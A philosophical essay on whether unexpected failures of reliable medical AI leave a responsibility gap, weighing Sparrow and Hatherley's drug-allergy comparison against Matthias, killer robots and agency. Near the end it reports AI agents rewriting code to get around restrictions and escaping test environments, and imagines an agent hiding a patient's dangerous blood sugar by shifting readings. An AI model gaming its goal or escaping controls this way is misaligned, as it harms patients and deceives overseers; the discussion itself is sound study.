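# Unexpected failures of reliable AI systems and the responsibility gap: the comparison with unforeseeable drug allergies

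## Responsibility, blame and the claim that learning machines leave a gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it seems right to hold someone morally responsible, but no suitable person can be found. Authors differ on the exact definition. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which discusses robots, lifts and diagnostic programs that learn. Their behaviour changes with experience, so neither their builders nor their operators can predict what they will do. Other writers took up the idea, including the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007.

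In 2019 Sparrow took a different line about medicine. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, a survey he wrote with Joshua Hatherley, compares the unexpected failure of a reliable AI system to an allergic drug reaction that no one could reasonably have anticipated. Such a reaction is a misfortune, sometimes a fatal one, but few people think it leaves a responsibility gap. If the machine was reliable enough for its task, perhaps its failure leaves no gap either, because nobody did wrong.

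Whether the comparison works depends a good deal on what "responsible" means, and people use the word for several things at once.

### What "responsible" can mean

A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic that gives a patient a severe allergic reaction is causally responsible for the reaction, in the sense that her prescription helped bring it about. This is not a criticism of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She has caused the explosion, but whether she is to blame for it is a further question.

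Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position. The doctor's duties include asking about allergies, reading the patient's record and knowing the drug's common risks. She has these duties whether or not anything goes wrong.

Moral responsibility is about how other people may rightly respond to her. If she is morally responsible for the reaction, she is a proper candidate for blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on AI and responsibility, points out that blame need not follow, because the harm may be too slight to punish anyone for.

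Legal liability is exposure to what a court may order, such as a punishment or a payment to the patient. It often follows moral fault, but not always. Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), gives the example of an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled water, which a person commits even if she did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that she was doing it. Conversely, someone who breaks a vase through mere carelessness is morally to blame but not guilty of criminal damage. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, note that civil liability can also exist without fault. A company might therefore owe the patient money even if no one is to blame.

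These distinctions owe much to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart on Responsibility*, a chapter on his scheme, lists the four senses as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Capacity responsibility means having the mental powers a person needs to be responsible for anything, which very young children lack.

The claim that learning machines leave a gap is about moral responsibility. No one in the dispute denies that people cause these machines to exist, or that developers have duties. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* even argues that unpredictable machines make developers' duties heavier, since they must think harder in advance about what could go wrong. Matthias makes the claim slightly less clear by treating moral responsibility and legal liability together. The legal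 half is much easier to answer, because a legislature can decide that producers must pay whether or not they are at fault, though it cannot decide that they deserve blame.

### Wrongdoing, excuses and justifications

Wrongdoing is failing to do what morality required, given what one knew or should have known at the time. Some philosophers use the word more broadly, for any harmful act that the facts, known or unknown, did not justify. A careful doctor whose patient has a severe enough unforeseeable reaction to a drug does wrong by the broader standard, though her ignorance excuses her, but she does nothing that needs excusing by the narrower one. The suggestion that nobody did wrong when a reliable AI system failed makes sense only by the narrower standard.

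A person is blameworthy if they are a fitting target of blame, which normally requires that they did wrong and had no excuse. A doctor who forgets to ask about allergies does wrong. If she forgot while treating forty casualties of a train crash alone, she still ought to have asked, but she has an excuse, and most people would think it unfair to blame her. If she instead knew about the allergy but gave the antibiotic because the infection was about to kill the patient and she had no other drug to hand, and she stood ready to treat the reaction, she has a justification, which means she acted rightly even though she knowingly did harm.

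Duff adds that a person who has harmed someone owes that person an explanation, even when the explanation will clear her. If a neighbour has driven into your parked car, you should not blame him straight away, because the steering may have failed without warning or a child may have run into the road. But you can fairly criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. Duff calls the neighbour answerable for the damage, but liable only if his answer is not good enough. He thinks people are morally answerable even for pure accidents. So the doctor owes her patient an account of what happened whether or not she did anything wrong. Similarly, someone who says that a person "should answer" for what an AI system did may want an explanation, a culprit, or both.

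### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for something only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. The doctor fails the control condition if a pharmacist hands over a drug other than the one she prescribed. She fails the knowledge condition if she asked about allergies and checked the record but found no hint of trouble.

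Every doctor knows that some patient will eventually react badly to a drug. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers disagree about whether this general awareness meets the knowledge requirement for moral responsibility. Some hold that a person must have believed that exactly the kind of harm that occurred might result, while others require only a belief that someone might be harmed. Many instead ask what the person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not she did foresee it. The disagreement matters for AI because a developer generally knows that a system will sometimes fail but does not know how.

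Ignorance does not always excuse. In *But What Does that Say About Me?*, a paper on negligence, Greenberg gives a standard case in which a doctor prescribes a drug to which her patient is allergic because she neglected to find out about his allergies. Her ignorance is culpable because she should have known. Hart illustrates the idea with a short exchange in which one person pleads that he just didn't think, and the other replies, "But you should have thought."

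The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse, here the failure to ask, a "benighting act", meaning an act or omission by which a person leaves herself ignorant. On the usual view, blame for the allergic reaction traces back to this lapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle this raises. If blame requires awareness, the doctor is to blame for not asking only if she realised at the time that not asking was wrong. If she did not realise it, she is to blame only if a still earlier lapse explains why, and the same condition applies to that lapse. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude that all blame must trace back to somebody knowingly doing wrong. Since that is probably rare, most everyday blame for carelessness would be a mistake.

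Most philosophers think Zimmerman and Rosen are wrong, though they disagree about why. William FitzPatrick replies that the doctor can be to blame for her ignorance if it was reasonable to expect her, given her abilities and situation, to find out, and if laziness, arrogance or some similar vice explains why she didn't. The responsibility gap can be a special problem about machines only if something like this is right. If Zimmerman and Rosen were right, a far larger gap would already cover most human carelessness, and learning machines would add little to it.

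The fact that nobody knew an AI system would fail proves very little on its own. The people who built, sold and used the system are free of blame only if none of them should have known.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for the results of a machine unless it fails to work as the manufacturer specified, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual transfers responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator because it tells her what the machine will do and so gives her control over it. Even a candle has an implicit manual. A person who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles do not explode in normal use.

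Learning machines, he thinks, break this rule. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it, and control includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it operates, in response to surroundings that its makers do not control.
3. Makers and operators therefore cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do in a particular situation.
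4. So they lack the control that responsibility requires, and holding them responsible would be unjust.
5. Society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that the traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.
6. Giving them up is not realistic, because simpler machines cannot do the work.

Knowledge is part of control here, whereas many philosophers treat the two as separate conditions for responsibility, so a claim about prediction becomes a claim about control. Porter and colleagues separate the two again. They describe one loss of control over what a system can do, and another over how it gets from input to output, which engineers increasingly cannot explain.

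The claim about prediction rests on technical grounds. In a conventional program, the programmer writes each instruction and can go back and check it. A neural network stores its knowledge in a large table of numerical weights that no one can read as a list of rules, so people can only test the network and see how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. If it keeps learning this way in everyday use, its behaviour may change after testing, and errors become part of how it works. The programmer, in Matthias's phrase, turns from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. If the makers fix a network's weights before release, they still cannot read its behaviour off the weights, but the network does not change after they test it.

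His examples vary, but in each the behaviour came from what the machine had learned after it left its makers. A Mars vehicle learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and drives into a hole. An adaptive lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

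The remaining example, a medical one, fits the argument less well. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, in places that have no experienced pathologist. The programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which can seriously harm a patient. Matthias says that the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knew the machine's limits beforehand, and he adds in a note that society has chosen a risky technology because the benefits outweigh the risks. But then the programmer escapes blame by having made a defensible choice about a known risk, which has little to do with loss of control. People talk about drugs with known side effects in much the same way.

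The argument still has followers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates it for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and says that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. Complete control is a demanding standard, since nobody has it over a dog or a car either. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the debate into "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be resolved, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. It puts Matthias with the fatalists. This is a little harsh, since he ends by asking for changes in moral practice and law that would deal with the problem.

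### Missing culprits and many hands

Two other problems are easy to mistake for a responsibility gap. One is a lack of information about who is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates this with chewing gum. You step in some, and somebody is to blame for dropping it, but you will never find out who. In the doctor's case, the equivalent would be a mislabelled bottle from a pharmacy where no one can establish who put the label on.

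The other is what philosophers call the problem of many hands, where many people contributed to a harm and each one's share is hard to work out. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, no one had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and a weak response to accident reports among the causes. Such disasters are hard to pin on one person because several people share the blame.

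In a true gap, no one would be to blame even if investigators knew what everyone did and what everyone knew. Many AI failures that look like gaps at first would probably turn out, on inspection, to be cases of many hands. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* does not distinguish the two when it says that the lack of control makes it hard to blame any one individual.

### Where the drug comparison strikes

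One reply to Matthias is that responsibility does not require control at the moment of the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. The chapter argues that he is responsible, even though he could not steer, because he knew that a seizure might come and chose to drive. This looks right, but it depends on his knowing the risk. Duff treats a driver who loses consciousness in an unforeseeable fit as bearing no responsibility for the crash. The chapter grants that there may still be a gap where no one could have foreseen the consequences.

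Sparrow and Hatherley apply the drug comparison to those remaining cases. They argue that even if no one could have predicted what the machine did, a responsibility gap does not follow. Doctors are uncertain about the effects of nearly everything they prescribe, but uncertainty alone does not stop people from holding them responsible for prescribing well or badly. Sparrow and Hatherley see no gap when a doctor prescribes well and the patient reacts badly anyway, or when a reliable machine fails in a way no one could reasonably have anticipated.

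Matthias has a reply of sorts in a footnote. He admits that people can predict a learning machine statistically, for example by knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best possible performance. But he says this is no guarantee against errors, and so is no use in settling who is responsible. However, a doctor has no such guarantee either, and relies mostly on statistics of this kind when she prescribes.

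He also makes a concession early in the paper that helps his opponents. He imagines that, before the Mars vehicle learns anything, a technician on Earth steers it by remote control through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. His answer to who is responsible is "In fact, nobody", and he says society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents that are no one's fault. He does not call this a gap. So he needs a reason why the same accident becomes a moral problem once the vehicle has learned to drive itself. The only reason he gives is that nobody had enough control over it, but the technician didn't have enough control either.

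## Sparrow and Hatherley's argument, premise by premise

The argument takes up about two pages of *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, where responsibility is the ninth of twelve risks of medical AI (section 3.9 in the preprint). Sparrow and Hatherley begin by asking who should be responsible when a decision that depended on an AI system turns out badly. Their candidates are the manufacturer, the designer, the institution that bought the system, the physician and, "most controversially", the machine.

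They then summarise Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines, and add that blaming the machine would not help, because guilt, shame and punishment make little sense for machines. This last point comes from Sparrow's 2007 paper on weapons. Their reply is roughly as follows.

1. Uncertainty is everywhere in medicine, and it does not stop people from assigning moral or legal responsibility.
2. A responsibility gap would arise only if the machine had agency, or at least "pseudo-agency", meaning enough agency to imply that it might sometimes be morally, and not just causally, responsible for the outcome.
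3. No AI system on the horizon in 2019 had either.
4. So people should think of an AI system as reliable or fallible in the way that a cancer drug is.
5. The designer is responsible for the system's design and performance, the physician and the institution usually share responsibility for using it, and the physician is responsible for acting on its output. When something goes wrong, one should ask whether any of them failed in their duties.
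6. If the machine was reliable enough at the task people expected it to perform, there may have been no wrongdoing, even though it failed.
7. Such a failure no more involves a responsibility gap than an allergic reaction to a drug that no one could reasonably have anticipated.

In the original, the sentence about reliability comes after the one about allergy, and reads like the reason why the comparison holds.

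### Uncertainty and the cancer drug

Sparrow and Hatherley illustrate the first premise with a patient who dies because a cancer did not respond to treatment. The doctor remains responsible for choosing that treatment. Her moral responsibility for the death depends on whether the choice was justified, given what she knew about the chance that the cancer would respond.

So she can be responsible for the decision without being responsible for the death. Suppose she chose a drug that works in 60% of such cases over one that works in 30%, and it failed. She chose well, but she is still responsible for the choice. If she chose the worse drug because she had read nothing on the subject for ten years, she may be to blame for the death as well. Similarly, a doctor may not know how an AI system will perform on a particular patient, but other people can judge whether she was reasonable to rely on it.

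The chemotherapy example is a good answer to part of Matthias's argument. If being unable to predict the individual case were enough to create a responsibility gap, there would be one every time chemotherapy failed. But cancer doctors usually have some idea of how likely treatment is to fail, so the example fits a known chance of failure better than a kind of failure nobody had thought of. This is presumably why Sparrow and Hatherley later introduce the allergic reaction.

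Earlier in the survey, Sparrow and Hatherley borrow another drug comparison from the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. If prescribing these drugs was reasonable, it could also be reasonable to rely on an AI system whose workings nobody can explain, as long as it is generally reliable. The comparison concerns whether doctors may use something they don't understand, and it doesn't settle who is responsible when it goes wrong. Sparrow and Hatherley also limit the comparison to medical outcomes narrowly conceived, since patients may want explanations as well as cures.

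### Which premises carry the conclusion

If a gap requires a machine with some agency (premise 2), and no machine has any (premise 3), then there is no gap, so the argument needs no other premises. But anyone who agrees with Matthias will reject premise 2. People can lack control over a machine, which is what worries him, even if the machine is not an agent of any kind.

Sparrow and Hatherley give little argument for premise 2. They probably think that people lose responsibility only when something else takes it over. If a colleague takes over the doctor's patient and makes a mistake, the colleague is responsible for it. Unlike a drug, a machine that was enough of an agent could take over in the same way and relieve the doctor of responsibility. But the machine could not feel guilt or suffer punishment, so no one would be left to blame.

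Sparrow's later remarks fit this reading. In the newspaper column *人工智能怎樣融入醫療* ("How AI fits into medicine"), the director of a Hong Kong bioethics centre describes a talk Sparrow gave in April 2021 (區, 2021). Sparrow asked whether an AI system that does a diagnosing doctor's job, and improves its own algorithm, might count to some degree as a moral agent that should answer for its own mistakes. He argued that it could not and should not, and that developers and users may not shift the blame onto a black box that nobody fully understands. He was using the idea in premise 2 to keep people responsible, although the premise can look like a way of excusing them.

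The conclusion also follows without premise 2. If someone failed in a duty, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If no one did, the case is like the allergic reaction, and again there is no gap. This version relies on premises 5, 6 and 7, and on premise 4 to justify treating AI systems and drugs alike. It is the better argument because a follower of Matthias cannot dismiss it just by denying that gaps have anything to do with agency.

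Sparrow and Hatherley tell the reader to look for failed obligations and "attribute responsibility accordingly", but they do not discuss what happens when the person who failed has a good excuse. A doctor alone with forty casualties, for instance, fails in a duty but is not blameworthy. Sparrow and Hatherley could probably treat this case as they treat the allergy, since people often excuse overworked doctors without thinking that there is a puzzle about responsibility.

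### What the allergy comparison adds

The comparison applies only once an investigation has found that the designer, the hospital and the physician all did what they should have done. It adds the conclusion that such cases leave no responsibility gap, but it does not show that anyone is innocent.

Even this goes further than the sentence about allergy, which is only a comparison. Someone could agree that the AI failure creates no more of a responsibility gap than the allergic reaction does, and conclude that both create one. Sparrow and Hatherley rely on readers to find this absurd, and most readers probably will. Anyone who believes in a special gap for AI therefore has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or accept that unforeseeable drug allergies create responsibility gaps too.

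The absence of wrongdoing can also be used to argue for a gap. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022), an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post, points out that once people have justifiably decided to use an AI system, they have little control over what it does. If a decision to risk a bad outcome was justified and neither negligent nor reckless, it may not be enough to make anyone morally responsible. Sparrow and Hatherley could accept all of this and object only to calling the result a gap.

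Sparrow and Hatherley's own claim is cautious. They write that in some cases it "may well be appropriate" to conclude that no one did wrong, that these "may include" cases where the AI behaved unexpectedly, and that with a sufficiently reliable machine there "may be no wrongdoing". They do not claim that every unexpected failure is free of wrongdoing, or that everyone involved with a reliable machine is blameless.

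If a machine turns out not to be reliable enough, it doesn't follow that someone did wrong, though the words "as long as the machine is sufficiently reliable" might suggest it. An honest trial of a decent size can, by bad luck, make a poor system look good. The people who then relied on the system would have acted properly, because whether they did wrong depends on the evidence they had.

### The footnote

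In the survey's third footnote, attached to the sentence about reliability, Sparrow and Hatherley accept that learning systems can be hard to predict, and they say that this affects people's duties. Designers have "an obligation to try to reduce the uncertainty" about how the machine will perform in any given case. Physicians must consider this unpredictability when deciding whether to defer to the machine. Sparrow and Hatherley add that the makers and prescribers of drugs have "the very same obligations".

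So a designer who did nothing to find out how a system might fail cannot defend himself by saying that its failure was unpredictable, because he had a duty to make it more predictable. The footnote also shows that the comparison is partly between people. The designer is supposed to be in the same position as the drug company, and the doctor who relies on the system in the same position as the doctor who prescribes the drug, whatever the differences between a neural network and a molecule.

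The footnote does not mention the hospital, although the hospital often decides which system doctors use and on which patients. Sparrow and Hatherley also give the manufacturer no duties of its own when they divide up responsibility for AI, although it was first on their list of candidates. This omission is odd if the designer is an employee and the company decides how much testing to pay for.

### A missed tumour

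Imagine a program that reads chest scans for lung tumours. In a careful trial on adults, it missed 4% of the tumours, and radiologists reading the same scans missed 7%. A hospital that scans 500 people with lung tumours each year could expect about 20 misses with the program and 35 without it. The program misses a tumour in one man, who later dies. Earlier treatment would probably have saved him.

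Suppose first that everyone did their job. The designer published the miss rate and the program's known weaknesses. The hospital checked that its patients and scanners were like those in the trial. The physician asked the man about his symptoms and found nothing to suggest cancer. Then no one did wrong. The physician is causally responsible because she relied on a mistaken report, but her decision was reasonable. She should still explain to the family what happened.

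This version is closer to the cancer drug than to the allergy, because the hospital knew that the program would miss about 20 tumours a year, though it could not know whose. It would be more like the unforeseeable allergy if the program had missed a plum-sized tumour, which any radiologist would have seen, because the man had a rare kind of surgical clip in his chest that no one had any reason to think could affect the result. In that case, Sparrow and Hatherley would again say that no one did wrong and that there is no gap. But showing that no one had reason to suspect the clip would take some investigation, because the 4% miss rate alone would not establish it.

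Now suppose that the man's tumour was behind his heart, and that the designer knew from internal tests that the program missed 15% of tumours there but left this out of the documentation. The designer did wrong, but the hospital and the physician did not, unless they had some way of finding out. The program's overall miss rate may still be 4%, which is better than the radiologists' rate. The "may" in premise 6 matters because the program could well count as reliable enough for its task even though someone is to blame for the death.

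If the man's tumour was at the top of his lung, where the program works well, the designer's silence probably didn't contribute to the miss. The designer still did wrong by hiding the weakness, but is not to blame for this death unless the hospital would have bought a better program had it known. So to blame someone for a harm, we have to show that they failed in a duty and that the failure contributed to the harm.

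In another version, the patient is a child, and the hospital used the program although the designer had tested it only on adults and had said so. The hospital did wrong, because no one had measured how often the program misses tumours in children, and it was not built to read their scans. Elsewhere in the survey, Sparrow and Hatherley raise a similar worry about real programs for detecting skin cancer. Developers had trained these programs almost entirely on images of fair-skinned people, so they might not help anyone else. A clinic that used one on dark-skinned patients without checking would be making the same mistake as the hospital.

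If the physician knew about the trial and kept quiet, she did wrong too, and so did the designer if the sales staff were told to recommend the program for children. But if the child needed an answer that night and no radiologist was available, using the program might have been justified, provided the doctors treated its answer with suspicion.

Finally, suppose that the man was coughing blood and losing weight, the program found nothing, and the physician sent him home without further tests. She acted wrongly, because his symptoms were good evidence that something was the matter, and a clear scan report was not a good enough reason to ignore them. Sparrow and Hatherley discuss this tendency to trust a usually accurate machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. They cite the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose operators disregarded troubling signs in their patients because they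 had come to trust the machine over their own expertise.

The physician might defend herself by citing another passage from the same survey. Just after the allergy argument, Sparrow and Hatherley write that whenever a machine produces better outcomes for patients than humans doing the same task, "it will be obligatory to defer". She could argue that she was obliged to defer to the program because it was better than radiologists.

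The best answer is that the program was better at reading scans, but she had to decide whether a man who was coughing blood needed more tests, and she had his symptoms to consider, which the program lacked. This fits the footnote that physicians should take a system's unpredictability into account before deferring, but Sparrow and Hatherley do not specify when physicians should stop deferring. That will be harder to decide when a system uses the symptoms and medical history along with the scan. A physician who overrides such a system may be ignoring better advice than her own, but if she defers to it, she may not be able to tell when it has gone badly wrong.

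### The 2019 commentaries

The journal published several commentaries in the same issue, one of them specifically about responsibility. In *Possible Responses to the Problem of Responsibility*, Chou (2019) imagines a future "Dr. Super AI" that reasons much better than most human doctors and has some autonomy, but lacks certain human characteristics, and so falls somewhere between a machine and a human. Chou thinks the responsibility gap can be overcome even then, because if people can distinguish the types of mistake Dr. Super AI makes, they can find the party responsible for each type. Chou expects this to work at least until AI robots develop human emotions and moral awareness.

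This fits Sparrow and Hatherley's conclusion but not their argument for it. They avoid the gap by denying that the machine is any sort of agent, whereas Chou allows it a fair amount of independence and still expects to find someone responsible. If Chou is right, premise 2 sets too weak a condition for a gap, since a machine could have something like pseudo-agency without producing one. Sorting mistakes by type would work well for the hidden weakness, the child's scan and the ignored symptoms. It is less clear how it would help with the surgical clip, where only the program made a mistake.

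Other contributors say less about responsibility. Lin (2019), in *The Discursive Paradox of AI Criticism*, briefly asks who is responsible for an intelligent medical system's mistakes, but mainly complains that critics of AI dwell on relations between people and machines and neglect relations between people. Most of the rest had other concerns. Cai (2019) wrote about the power of data to displace doctors' knowledge, Wang (2019) about privacy and the law, and Liu (2019) about who should set the ethical limits of AI. Ye Jinzhou's *Need for Caution in Promoting AI* (2019) urged readers, in general terms, to consider the dangers before embracing the technology. Later, in the same journal, Ye (2023) took a gloomier view than Sparrow and Hatherley, writing that responsibility becomes "difficult, if not impossible" to attribute once AI is involved in decisions.

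Another piece in the issue, *對“AI醫生”的兩點反思* (2019) ("Two reflections on 'AI doctors'"), goes further than premise 3 and holds that medical AI will never have the legal and moral agency of human doctors. Sparrow and Hatherley say that no one can rule out machines developing such agency in the future, and premise 3 is only about the systems under consideration in 2019.

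## Whether an AI system is more like a drug or more like an agent

Twelve years before he compared AI failures to drug allergies, Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that some machines would leave a responsibility gap. He asked whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He thought there might be no one, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical. The weapons he had in mind would have what was later called "pseudo-agency". They help show what he and Hatherley meant when they wrote that a responsibility gap requires a machine with some agency, and that no machine yet had any.

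### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the machine made no mistake about its target or its orders, and that it knew what would probably happen. It also had reasons, though not good enough ones. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten other enemy troops, test its weapons, or avenge some robots that the enemy had recently destroyed.

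The program that missed a tumour made a mistake, whereas Sparrow's aircraft did exactly what it set out to do.

He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without this, he argues, treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. But even in 2007 he accepted that accidents happen in war and that sometimes no one can justly be blamed for them. He objected only to weapons that typically leave no one responsible.

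Sparrow considers three candidates for blame, starting with the programmer. The programmer may have warned the buyers that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on the risk when they sent it into battle. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow says that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

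The commander is a better candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and he is still responsible for the decision to fire if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow thinks the same might be true of an autonomous weapon if its autonomy meant only that people could not always predict its actions. But if the weapon really chose its own targets, the officer's orders would influence its actions without determining them, and he would have to answer for decisions he did not control. Sparrow admits that the exact nature of this freedom "must remain somewhat mysterious", which is a weakness, since his case against blaming the officer depends on that freedom.

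The machine is the only remaining candidate for responsibility. Holding it responsible would mean treating it as a fit target for punishment, and Sparrow thinks that nothing counts as punishment unless the offender suffers. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if we could feel sorry for the robot and would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever be like this. If one were, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a human soldier would defeat the purpose of keeping persons out of danger.

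### Child soldiers

A machine could therefore be too independent for its commander to be responsible for what it does, yet not be responsible itself. Sparrow explains this by comparing such machines to child soldiers. Children can make decisions and act on them, but they don't understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. The adults who send them to fight don't fully control them either. He says that when child soldiers kill civilians, no one is responsible.

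Sparrow describes a zone with fuzzy edges between things with little or no autonomy and full moral agents. Things below the zone can cause harm but cannot be morally responsible for it. If anyone is responsible, it is whoever put them where they did the harm. Full moral agents are responsible for their own actions. Things inside the zone have something like goals of their own, enough that we can no longer attribute their actions to the people who set them going, but they are not fully responsible either. In 2007 Sparrow placed existing weapons well below the zone. He found it easy to imagine later weapons entering it, but hard to imagine any becoming full moral agents.

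Reliability doesn't determine whether something falls in the zone. Sparrow remarks that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Yet the child may leave a responsibility gap even if she nearly always kills the right person, while the bomb leaves none, however badly it misses.

This is why the 2019 paper is consistent with Sparrow's 2007 view of autonomous weapons. A cancer drug is like an artillery shell in that the person who chose to use it can answer for that choice, however uncertain the result. Sparrow and Hatherley say that medical AI is fallible in the way a cancer drug is, which also places it below the zone where no one can be held responsible.

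The fit is not perfect, because *Killer Robots* sometimes reads as if unpredictability were enough to create a responsibility gap, as Matthias had argued. Sparrow also sees a serious difficulty in holding a fighter pilot responsible when the computer that marks other aircraft as friend or foe is wrong. A physician who relies on an AI diagnosis is in much the same position, but in 2019 Sparrow and Hatherley simply asked whether it was reasonable for her to rely on it. That is a better way to treat the pilot too, at least if his computer is no more of an agent than a radar set.

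### Whoever arms a child

The best-known reply to Sparrow accepts that the zone exists but denies that killer robots could create a responsibility gap by falling within it. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) discusses the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys. It argues that if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, no one was fully morally responsible for his death.

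Simpson and Müller think that child soldiers are a different matter. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and nearby countries, and its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. This is partly because Kony's cause was wicked, but also because, Simpson and Müller argue, it is negligent to give a child the tools for any task that needs more skill or moral sense than the child has, even if the task is permissible. A person who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent in the same way. Negligent people are responsible for what follows, so a commander who sends out a nearly autonomous robot is likewise responsible for its unjust killings.

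This argument is convincing about child soldiers, and would be equally convincing about a hospital that let a half-tested system prescribe drugs. But it works only if using the system was negligent. Suppose engineers had tested Sparrow's aircraft for years, and it had treated prisoners better than human pilots do. If it then bombed the column for reasons of its own, it would be hard to accuse the commander of the same negligence as someone who arms a child.

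Suppose two parents leave their toddler for an hour with a neighbour's thirteen-year-old daughter, who has looked after many children without trouble. She loses her temper and shuts him outside in the cold. The parents were not negligent, and most people would hold the girl only partly responsible. If the Bulger case leaves a responsibility gap, this one seems to leave a smaller one, even though the parents deliberately relied on her. Someone who took every care before using a nearly autonomous machine would be in the same position as these parents. So the charge of negligence does not remove Sparrow's gap where people have taken due care, and he and Hatherley apply the drug comparison to those cases.

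Simpson and Müller deal separately with simpler machines, such as automatic lifts, using an account of how reliable a machine must be. They suggest that the dividing line may be whether a system can decide on its own ends. Which side Sparrow's aircraft falls on depends on why it killed the prisoners. If it killed them to save money, frighten the enemy or test its weapons, it may only have chosen a terrible means to ends the army had given it. If it killed them for revenge, it had an end of its own, and only in that case is it clearly in the zone.

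### Systems that plan and act

The best-known medical AI systems of 2019 classified images. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that people don't usually regard such systems as agents, because the systems only predict and categorise. A program that classifies chest scans is still such a system, however good it has become, and it would still be strange to call it a pseudo-agent.

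Many newer systems do more than this. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree and list seven capacities that contribute to it: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about the value of different actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts work when the floor is dusty has some of these capacities to a small extent. AI agents that run on large language models have more, and can work through long tasks in many steps.

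*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes AI as changing from a tool to an actor. An AI agent can book a train from Paris to London as well as recommend one. It can even hire people through a website built for this purpose, where an advertisement in an agent's name asked for someone to meet the agent's user at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 on 13 February 2026 with a cold Pepsi.

Medicine has been slower to adopt AI agents. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, discuss networks of agents that might order tests or adjust doses by themselves, but say that researchers have tried only a few in health care. Bisson et al. (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Medical AI Agents*, expect that agents may soon take part in medical decisions with little or no real-time human oversight.

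Ranisch and Salloch also mention agents that changed their surroundings to reach a goal, for example by rewriting code to get around a restriction. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents got out of their test environments.

Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to keep diabetic patients' blood sugar readings within a safe range. The agent partly achieves this by moving the readings to times of day when blood sugar is usually low, so no one notices that one patient's blood sugar is dangerously high every evening. The hospital chose the goal but not this method. A drug can harm a patient unexpectedly, but it does not look for ways around the doctor's instructions.

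The drug comparison fits somewhat less well here, but it doesn't follow that the agent is in Sparrow's zone. Facal (2026) points out in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that computer scientists often call a system an agent without meaning that it has much moral responsibility. According to Chai and Railton, people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, which are free to choose sub-goals and make plans. If Simpson and Müller are right that the line depends on whether a system chooses its own ends, most of today's agents are still below it.

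### The case for treating them as agents

The philosopher Christian List thinks there are good reasons to see many AI systems as agents in a fairly full sense. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets three conditions for free will. The system must act towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we can explain its behaviour well without supposing that it does.

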